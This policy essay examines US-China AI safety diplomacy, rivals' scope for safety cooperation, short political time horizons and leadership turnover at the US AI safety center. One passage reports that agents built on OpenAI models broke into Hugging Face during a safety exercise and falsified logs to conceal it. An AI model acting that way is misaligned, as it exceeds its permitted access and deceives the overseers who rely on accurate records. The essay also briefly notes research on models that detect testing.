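Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but by his account it wasn't particularly interested. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in both capitals, but in May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI.

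That same month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This is a good argument for persuading American sceptics, but it could put off Chinese officials because it describes safety talks as a way of gathering intelligence.

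The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

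The two governments described their agreement differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other term. More importantly, the two sides seemed to classify the talks differently. China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of the regular consultations on trade, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the talks are part of trade diplomacy, a dispute over tariffs or chips can interrupt them, even though an incident channel is supposed to work during such disputes.

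Days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi. His statement was consistent with the agreement, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without sharing rules, but it left little room for the dialogue to expand.

An incident channel also needs reporting rules and people to run it. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign the work to technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety agencies. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished research accidents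 from deliberate attacks, and thought that any incident affecting nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly.

The American half of this system depends on companies reporting incidents voluntarily, as the US center asked them to do in guidance issued in October. If a company doesn't report an incident, Washington might have nothing to tell Beijing. Agents can also hide what they have done. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs.

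The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The AI safety agencies do this kind of testing, and the exchange would have been the first of its kind between these governments. Published accounts of the summit describe no such exchange and mention no separate session of the dialogue that was due by November.

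| Promise | State of play in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September; neither government has published a threshold or named who will staff it |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it; no public account of it |
| Humans involved in all major military decisions | Bessent described it on television; no written statement from the summit includes it |
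| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump announced them on 20 November without details |

Bessent presented the promise on military AI as one of the main achievements of the trip, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) does support the general idea, reporting that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control. But human involvement could mean a commander who weighs the evidence for an hour or one who presses a button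 when the system prompts him.

Trump's announcement of joint guardrails was the bigger surprise, because he had ruled out governing AI with Xi less than two months earlier. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nobody outside the two governments knows what the guardrails are or whether officials had discussed them before he spoke.

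The rivalry continued on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent insisted that the military promise had nothing to do with competition. The sequence of events gives his claim some support. In 2024 a dispute over export controls took over the talks in Switzerland, but in 2026 the leaders still discussed AI at a summit three days after new controls were introduced. So far, however, the talks have continued because they require very little of either side.

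### Can rivals cooperate on safety at all?

Whether governments in a race will share anything of value, which sceptics can reasonably doubt, depends on what they would be sharing. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort safety research by four dangers of cooperating on it. Joint work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software.

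Verification and shared protocols are less risky areas for joint research. Verification means checking that somebody is keeping an agreement, for example by confirming what a data centre's chips have been doing without seeing the model they ran. Shared protocols include standard ways to conduct a test or report an incident. Cooperating on evaluations of dangerous abilities is riskier because tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons contain information that states want to protect.

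This result is uncomfortable for AI safety agencies because those evaluations are their most valuable possessions. They can still share their testing procedures while keeping the questions secret. An agency can tell a rival, for example, that it gives a model ten attempts, removes the safeguards and has two people check each success. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be this kind of sharing.

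The safest things to share don't always help much. If Chinese officials learned exactly how the US center tests for hacking skills, they still wouldn't know whether the center had followed the procedure or reported the result honestly. They could find out through verification, but much of the technology for it is unfinished. Rivals can therefore cooperate on methods and warnings now at little risk, but the findings that would do most to slow a race will have to wait. Sceptics of cooperation have a decent case about those findings for now, but they are wrong about methods and warnings.

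The Cold War offers some evidence on how rivals can cooperate further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States helped the Soviet Union (and later Russia) and China keep their nuclear weapons safe, and when it failed to. He attributes the difference to how complicated the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A state can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing complicated equipment requires engineers from both sides to work together, and each side then risks revealing how its weapons work.

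In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the principle of permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. They did so partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt the idea, since a Soviet weapon in the hands of a rogue officer threatened Americans too, and they could explain it without revealing the design of an American warhead. An incident channel for AI, or advice to keep AI agents away from sensitive systems, is similar to sharing the principle of the lock, while helping a rival fix the safeguards inside its best model is more like working on the warhead.

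The history of nuclear treaties suggests that cooperation also depends on whether rivals are evenly matched and share a goal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one reading that Hatz reports, because it looked like a scheme to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fared better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Moscow worked on its text together during the Vietnam War. The treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards, which are inspections to check that they aren't diverting material into bombs.

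On that reading, China and the United States will cooperate seriously once both feel exposed to the same danger and neither expects to escape it by winning the race. Mythos moved them a little in this direction. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, doubts that they are close. In his view, America is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both still hope to gain from the race, and the modest results of September may be nearly all the two countries can achieve together.

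Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to AI. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has many peaceful uses, private companies build it, and digital systems are harder to detect than missiles. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after 1945. These differences make AI treaties harder to verify, but they weaken the case for sharing warnings much less, because a state can use a warning without fully trusting the sender.

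### Agreement among scientists, and one missing government

Scientists from rival countries have found it easier to agree than their governments have. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and agreed on a list of research priorities, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean agencies contributed, as did researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Singapore Consensus* compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts them both.

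The group met again in May 2026, with 13 countries represented. It updated its priorities to give more weight to models that detect when they are being tested, to checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI, and to making society more resilient when prevention fails. Contributors included Indian officials, Chinese companies and the European AI Office. The US center's staff are not on either year's list of contributors, though many other Americans are.

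Loss of control thus remained a shared research subject while it was gradually disappearing from the American mandate. But the contributors to the first document spoke for themselves, not their employers, and agreeing on what to study doesn't oblige anyone to fund the research or share results. Aircraft makers also share accident findings because regulators and investigators can demand them, a power that hardly any AI safety agency has.

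Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* build on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The 2025 edition credited the report with the backing of 33 governments, and the 2026 edition put the figure at 29. The two figures count different things, so the drop does not mean that four governments withdrew. The 33 includes the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first full report, plus the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which also nominated experts. The 29 includes only national governments.

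The only real loss was the United States. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason. The decision fits Kratsios's speech in New Delhi that month, but it could also have had a narrower cause, such as an objection to particular findings. A single refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

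American researchers still helped write the second edition, and it draws heavily on American work, so its science probably suffered little. But the United States backed only the first edition, so its government no longer has to answer for ignoring the second. China backed both, even though the network of agencies includes the United States and not China. The first edition is therefore the last scientific account of AI's dangers that both governments have supported.

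## Why short political time horizons work against long-term AI strategy

US backing for the International AI Safety Report lapsed, and other commitments to AI safety can lapse as easily, because the officials who make them serve for a few years and the work may take longer to produce results.

The term "short-termism" covers three problems that need different remedies. Politicians discount benefits that will arrive after they leave office. Voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Governments cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to a plan. For example, a president for life would have little reason to discount the future, but nobody could hold him to a promise. A politician who cared about the long term could still lose an election to one who handed out relief cheques.

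### A minister who counts only the years in office

Suppose an agency proposes a research programme on keeping AI agents under control. It costs 10 a year in years 0 to 2 and averts expected losses of 8 a year in years 3 to 22, for a total cost of 30 and a total expected benefit of 160. Even with future amounts discounted at 4% a year, the cost is 28.9 and the benefit is 100.5, so the programme is well worth funding.

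Suppose a programme costs 10 units a year in years 0 to 2 and saves 8 units a year in years 3 to 22. The minister who has to approve it has a 70% chance each year of staying in office for another, and counts only what happens while in office. The minister counts the year 0 cost in full, the year 1 cost at 70% and the year 2 cost at 49%, for a total of 10 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 21.9. When the savings begin in year 3, the minister has only a 34% chance of still being in office, and the savings count for less every year after that. They add up to 8 × (0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + … + 0.7²²) = 9.1. The minister therefore turns down a programme that would save the country more than five times its cost.

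| Chance of staying each year | Average time in office | Cost the minister counts | Benefit the minister counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 years | 21.9 | 9.1 |
| 82.5% | 5.7 years | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 90% | 10 years | 27.1 | 51.2 |
| 95% | 20 years | 28.5 | 88.0 |

The programme looks worthwhile only if the yearly chance of staying in office exceeds about 82%. A 70% chance has the same effect as an interest rate of 43% a year, and at that rate few long-term projects, such as bridges, would be worth building.

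Most real ministers are less selfish than this one. They may care about their reputation after they leave, or about a party that will still be in power. If the minister gives the years after leaving office just 9% of the weight of the years in office, the programme passes. Discounting alone is therefore a weak explanation for neglecting a programme with large and certain benefits. Discounting matters more when the benefits are smaller or uncertain, and nobody can say confidently how much loss a given piece of AI safety research will avert.

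### What voters reward

A minister might still fund prevention if it won votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether it does, using American spending on natural disasters. They collected the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, they calculated total disaster damage in the three years before each election, total federal spending on relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) and total federal spending on preparedness (such as flood control). Their statistical model controls for each county's lasting characteristics and the national swing in each election, so it mostly compares each county with itself over time.

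When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost an average of about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal budgets also favored relief, with an average of $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably have prevented less damage per dollar. But even a fraction of that return would have justified spending more.

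Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests rule out a simple preference for recent spending or quick results. Money spent in the year before an election won about as many votes as money spread over three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so a minister whose safety project produced quick results would still gain no votes from it. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to collective relief such as clearing a town's debris. This puts an AI safety agency at a disadvantage, because it gives no money to individuals and its greatest success would be that an attack didn't happen.

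Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust government also chose prevention, and it kept its lead after respondents read arguments for the other side. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. The surveys did not use random samples, and respondents could endorse prevention without giving anything up, but the ballot results suggest that their support is sincere.

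The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a new levee gets little attention. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite research showing that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. Short goes further in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) and tells officials who expect no reward from voters that they "are wrong". That seems too strong, because the presidents in the earlier study got no reward.

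If ignorance is the problem, publicity should help, and limited evidence suggests that it does. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democratic vote in 2000 held up 1.9% better in those communities than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that something else about them could explain the difference. ABC News offers a comparison with car safety, where federal officials crash cars into walls and publish the results. The US center may have security reasons for keeping its work on American models from the public, but doing so gives up its best chance of earning credit for the politicians who oversee it.

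### Promises a government will not want to keep

A government with patient ministers and well-informed voters can still fail to carry out a good plan. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why with the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so the government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once people have built houses, it makes sense to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. A law against building there would have worked better.

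Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan at the start depends on a promise about later conduct, but when the time comes, the government does better by breaking the promise. If people expect this, they act accordingly from the start. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia", because their government considers the whole future at every step. It also arises when everybody agrees on an unchanging goal. It occurs because a government choosing what is best today treats people's earlier decisions as settled, even though people based those decisions partly on what they expected it to do.

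Suppose a government threatens to withdraw any AI model whose safeguards fail. Good safeguards cost the developer 5, and a withdrawal would cost it far more. Once hospitals and banks depend on the model, however, withdrawing it would harm the country by 15, while leaving it in use causes expected harm of 10, so the government does better to leave it in use. A developer that foresees this skips the safeguards and saves 5, and the country bears the expected harm of 10. If the developer had believed the threat, it would have paid for the safeguards, and the government would not have needed to withdraw the model.

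Officials sometimes act despite the drawbacks, as the Commerce Department did with its order on Fable 5 in June 2026. But the department had not announced beforehand what would trigger such an order, so other developers learned little about which safeguards they would need to avoid one.

Elections also make promises less reliable because the next government may want something else. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme later received some credit for limiting the damage. Even a public-spirited minister has to allow for the risk of cancellation. If the next government has an even chance of cancelling the control research before year 3, the country's expected saving falls from 160 to 80. A few more risks of that size would make the research a bad investment, and the minister would be right to refuse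 it.

### Washington's changes of course

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither issuing the order nor revoking it required a vote in Congress.

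Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order was a clear case of a government failing to bind its successor. The two presidents wanted different things, and Trump was also keeping a campaign promise. The repeal did limited damage to safety work. Developers were no longer legally required to report, but the US center survived and kept its voluntary agreements with them until officials renegotiated those agreements.

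By June 2026 the same administration was inviting developers to show it their most capable models before release. Officials had changed their minds without an election because the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed them, which was a reasonable response to new evidence. This second reversal is hard to blame on short horizons, although an administration with a longer view might have prepared for such a model before it existed.

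Still, developers had little reason to plan around any of these policies. When the rules may change again soon, the cheapest course for a company is to do only what is currently required. A company that set up a reporting team in 2024 to comply with Biden's order saw the requirement disappear within months, and one that disbanded its team in 2025 may have regretted it a year later. In November 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make government reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

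The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest commitment. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reports.

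The accord shows all three problems. It gave the president a signing ceremony five weeks before the midterm elections and left most of the work to other people in later years. The timing doesn't prove the motive, because a summer of alarming incidents was reason enough to act. A more serious weakness is that the companies made their promises when the promises required little of them. If an auditor later tells a company to delay its most valuable product, the company could refuse without penalty, and the accord contains nothing that a later president could enforce.

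Still, a joint promise from six competitors slightly reduces each one's fear of slowing down alone. Outside auditors could also build a record that a future Congress could use when it writes binding rules.

### What the budgets say about priorities

ABC News puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The figures don't come from either government's accounts, but the comparison roughly fits the institute's own £66 million, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

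The center's current allocation of $10 million is very small by federal standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers, including the center's parent body, NIST. The center's allocation equals about one dollar in every 8,100 of that. The committee's summary presents NIST's research on AI, quantum science and other strategic fields as a way to "enhance American competitiveness".

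The government does fund AI when it expects visible results. A disaster averted by a tester probably wouldn't make the news the way a cure discovered with AI's help would. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the pledge came in July 2026, even though overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Spread over ten years, the $5 billion would still provide 50 times the center's annual budget each year.

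Short political horizons cannot explain why the United States funds its center far less generously than Britain funds its institute, because British politicians also face elections and lose their jobs. The gap must have other causes, such as the Trump administration's dislike of regulation. Short horizons might explain why both countries underspend, if they do.

Congress may close some of the gap. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill that would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить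 слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But an authorization only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in separate bills, normally every year, so a later Congress could leave the center in law and give it nothing extra.

### When the harm comes sooner

The worked example assumed that the programme would take three years to do any good, but AI has been moving faster than that. If serious harm is likely within a single term, even a minister who cares only about the current term has a selfish reason to prevent it.

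This reply is only partly right. If the programme starts to avert losses in year 1 instead of year 3, and everything else stays the same, the minister with a 70% chance of staying counts a benefit of 18.7. That is twice as much as before, but still less than the cost of 21.9. The programme becomes worthwhile for a minister with about a 74% chance of staying, down from about 82%, so faster progress would win over only ministers whose chances fall between those two figures.

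Research that takes three years cannot prevent a disaster in the first year, so a short-sighted minister who expects trouble soon might prefer to spend on emergency response, which will be ready in time and which voters can see. Agencies can do some useful safety work quickly, such as testing a finished model for a known danger. Finding out why AI systems misbehave takes longer, and a government frightened about the next twelve months may be even less willing to pay for it.

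### When a disaster changes minds

Incidents can make prevention popular, at least for a while. Experts had warned for years that floods could devastate California's Central Valley. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans, voters in California approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control by 64% to 36%. Most voters in Los Angeles County supported the measure too, although little of the money would protect them.

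The effect can fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put hurricane protection first. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

AI had its own series of incidents in 2026, and voters seem to have noticed. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than rogue agents. House members from both parties have since launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write AI bills and will also act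 as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, a role closer to relief than to prevention.

An alarmed public tends to favour protection against whatever has just gone wrong. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government spent heavily on airport security, and Healy and Malhotra think it may have spent too much. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems, and the classified tests in Trump's June order cover only cyber skills. An agency that studies dangers only after an incident will therefore have a good programme on hacking but may have very little on pathogens.

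Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define existential risks as those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and point out that nobody can learn from such a failure afterwards. Governments may respond in time if smaller, similar accidents happen first, but there is no guarantee that such accidents will happen.

### Elections as a remedy

When a government cannot bind its successors, they can reverse its mistakes. If Biden had been able to make his order permanent, Trump could also have made its revocation permanent. People who want AI safety policy to last usually have a particular policy in mind, and they might not want one they opposed to last.

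Supporters of the Republican bill of November 2026, for example, wanted to pass it before 3 January 2027, when Democrats would take control of the House. Vedomosti describes the effort as an attempt to entrench weak regulation. A law that gives the US center a secure budget could also make light rules for developers harder to undo. Whether that would serve global safety depends on what the rules require, not on how long they last.

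The November elections may lead to a correction if the incoming Democratic committee chairs carry out the investigations they have promised. However, voters can only correct problems they know about. They had heard about rogue agents from the news, but probably few knew that the center had stopped publishing its assessments or that it had never had much money.

### Does longer tenure make policy steadier?

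Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and faces no competitive election. In the worked example, a leader with a 95% chance of staying in office each year would count a benefit of 88.0 against a cost of 28.5 and approve the programme. If short tenure were the main obstacle to a long-term AI strategy, China should have a steadier strategy than its democratic rivals.

China's international AI policy has been steadier than America's, as its backing for both editions of the International AI Safety Report suggests. Its domestic policy has been less consistent. In April 2023 regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI, and in July they issued a milder version that exempted systems not offered to the public. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan omitted it. The most consistent feature of Chinese AI rules has been political control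 over what models say, which does not make people in other countries safer.

Long tenure has not produced a strong testing agency in China either, and the country still relies on a loose network of research institutes. Xi may expect to be in office when the benefits of caution arrive, but he also expects to be in office for the benefits of speed, and he has reason to care about those if he thinks China is behind in a race.

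Staying in power does not make a government's promises more believable either. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government never changes hands and still breaks its word, and a leader whom no court or legislature can restrain can do the same whenever it suits him. China's government enforced its zero-COVID policy for nearly three years, then abandoned most of it within weeks in December 2022, under the same leader who had championed it.

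China is only one case, and outsiders see little of how its leaders decide. But Britain's experience gives reason to doubt that keeping leaders in office longer is the solution. The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties since 2023, and its latest funding increase came under the third.

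## Leadership turnover and direction from the top of government

An AI safety agency can go through several leaders under the same head of government. The US center has changed leaders at least four times since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, including three times between April and July 2026.

| Head of the US center | Status | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left weeks after the change of president |
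| Acting heads, including Conrad Stosz | Acting | February 2025 to April 2026 | Commerce hired a director |
| Collin Burns | Director | A few days in April 2026 | The White House asked him to resign |
| Chris Fall | Director, later described as interim | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Acting, while also running NIST | Since July 2026 | Still in post in early December 2026 |

When Fall left, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). More than four months later, they had not done so. Raman, who was new to government leadership, had been sworn in as director of NIST, the center's parent body, on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He had run NIST for about three weeks when he also took over the center.

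The center's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so no legal deadline forces a decision, and Raman can carry on for as long as the administration likes. Acting heads of agencies whose directors do need confirmation can serve only for a limited time. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reports that the acting head of CISA, the civilian cyber agency, was running out of time in November. CISA has also lacked a confirmed director throughout Trump's second term, which suggests that the center's vacancy isn't necessarily a sign of hostility to AI testing.

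The people above the center and at its British counterpart have changed too.

| Post | Who has held it |
|---|---|
| White House AI chief | David Sacks from January 2025 until he stepped down in 2026; Jay Clayton since October 2026 |
| US Commerce Secretary | Gina Raimondo until January 2025; Howard Lutnick since February 2025 |
| Director of the UK institute | Oliver Ilott in its early years; Adam Beaumont as interim director in 2025; de Zoete and Burnikell were its directors in November 2026 |
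| UK technology secretary, responsible for the institute until July 2026 | Michelle Donelan until July 2024; Peter Kyle until September 2025; then Liz Kendall |

Britain has had leadership changes too, yet its institute kept growing and publishing, so turnover alone can't explain why the two agencies have fared so differently. The British changes were further apart, however, and nobody is known to have lost the institute's top job within days of getting it.

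### What a new director has to rebuild

An agency that relies on voluntary agreements has to persuade developers to give it access to their models. A company shares an unreleased model because it trusts the testers to protect its secrets and to contact the company before drawing alarming conclusions. The written agreement stays in force when a director leaves, but many of these understandings are personal and unwritten. The new director may also want different terms, and negotiating them leaves testers fewer days to examine the model before its release.

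Foreign agencies have a similar worry. If British testers find an unfixed flaw and want to tell their American colleagues, they need to know who will see the information and whether that person can keep it from being used for something else. A director with two years in the job can answer from experience, but a new one can only make promises and may leave before the flaw is fixed.

Turnover also makes it harder to hire. The center can't match what AI companies pay, so it has to attract good scientists with interesting work and a boss they want to work for. A candidate who would have to leave a well-paid job will reasonably ask who that boss will be in a year. Turnover also threatens projects that take longer than a director's tenure. Suppose each new director drops 30% of the projects under way. After three changes of director, only 34% of the original projects survive (0.7³), even though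 each cut was fairly modest. Staff who expect this will propose smaller projects, and slow research, such as finding out why models misbehave, will suffer most.

The center's record shows less damage than this reasoning suggests. Hindustan Times reports that the relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic that began under President Biden were still in place in June 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing about a month after the White House removed Burns. The center and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the month Fall left, and the center published its guidance on incidents under an acting director. Presumably its permanent staff continued the work.

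But published work can understate the harm from turnover, because it includes projects started earlier and leaves out those that people were afraid to start. The center has also lost staff, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which doesn't give the number who left or their reasons. If they include the people who kept the work going, the next change of director could do more harm than the last.

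### The Burns and Fall cases

Turnover disrupts an agency's continuity, while political selection, in which leaders gain or lose their posts because of their loyalties, reduces its independence. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A loyalist who runs an agency for ten years provides continuity but may never let it publish an unwelcome result. An agency that picked a new director by lottery every six months would be chaotic, but politicians could not choose who led it.

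The reason for Burns's removal matters more than the disruption it caused, which was minimal because he had been there for only days. According to MeriTalk, which cites the Washington Post, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Hansen, a MeriTalk reporter, found on Burns's LinkedIn profile that he had been on the company's technical staff since December 2024. The government was in a legal battle with Anthropic at the time, because the company had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

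Such an appointment raises a legitimate concern. Anthropic is one of a handful of companies whose models the center tests, and a director who had just left the company might go easy on it, or appear to. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the center, so a suspicious official could point to people moving in both directions. Federal ethics rules offer a milder remedy by normally keeping new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, but that would have kept Burns out of much of the center's most important work.

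Another explanation, which some officials believed, according to Hindustan Times, is that the White House was punishing Anthropic. Knowing whether it would also have rejected someone from OpenAI or Google would help show whether conflicts of interest or the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more, but that hasn't been tested. The appointment of Sacks, a venture capitalist, shows that ties to the industry didn't disqualify people from advising on AI, but it is weak evidence here because an adviser doesn't test his former employer's products.

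On either explanation, the case weakened the center's independence. Burns's employment history was public, and someone had hired him anyway. The White House then overruled that choice within days, for a reason unrelated to his work at the center. Future directors will know that they could lose the job just as fast, whereas most central bank governors serve a fixed term. Scientists at Anthropic, who know a lot about testing frontier models, are also likely to be more reluctant to apply.

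Fall's case is closer to pure turnover, as no public account suggests that he left over a finding or a political quarrel. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first administration, held senior posts in naval research and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. When he took over, a Commerce spokesperson told Hansen that he brought "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models.

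In July, a department official said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was interim, Bennet reports. This is plausible, because the department needed someone within about a week of Burns's removal and Fall was already there as an adviser to the deputy secretary. But the April statement announcing his appointment didn't describe him as a stopgap, and the explanation would be more convincing if officials had offered it before he resigned. Developers and foreign agencies also had to get used to a new director after three months, whether or not the department had planned it. If the department had planned it, it had three months' warning that it would need a successor.

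### What studies of other agencies found

The best-known evidence on political appointees comes from the political scientist David Lewis. His *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared several hundred federal programmes using grades from a scheme introduced by President George W. Bush's budget office. The scheme scored each programme from 0 to 100 on its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the score.

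After allowing for differences between programmes, Lewis found that those under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored several points lower on the 100-point scale than those under career civil servants. The appointees had more formal education on average and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the scores. Career managers had spent longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the job, both of which were related to the scores.

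The grades came from an administration that had appointed many of the managers itself, so bias in favour of its own people would have made the gap look smaller. However, presidents choose where to place appointees, and may pick programmes that were already in trouble or that they want to change. Statistical controls can't fully correct for this. Programmes also earned higher grades for clear goals and measurable results, which are easier to show for a loan programme than for research.

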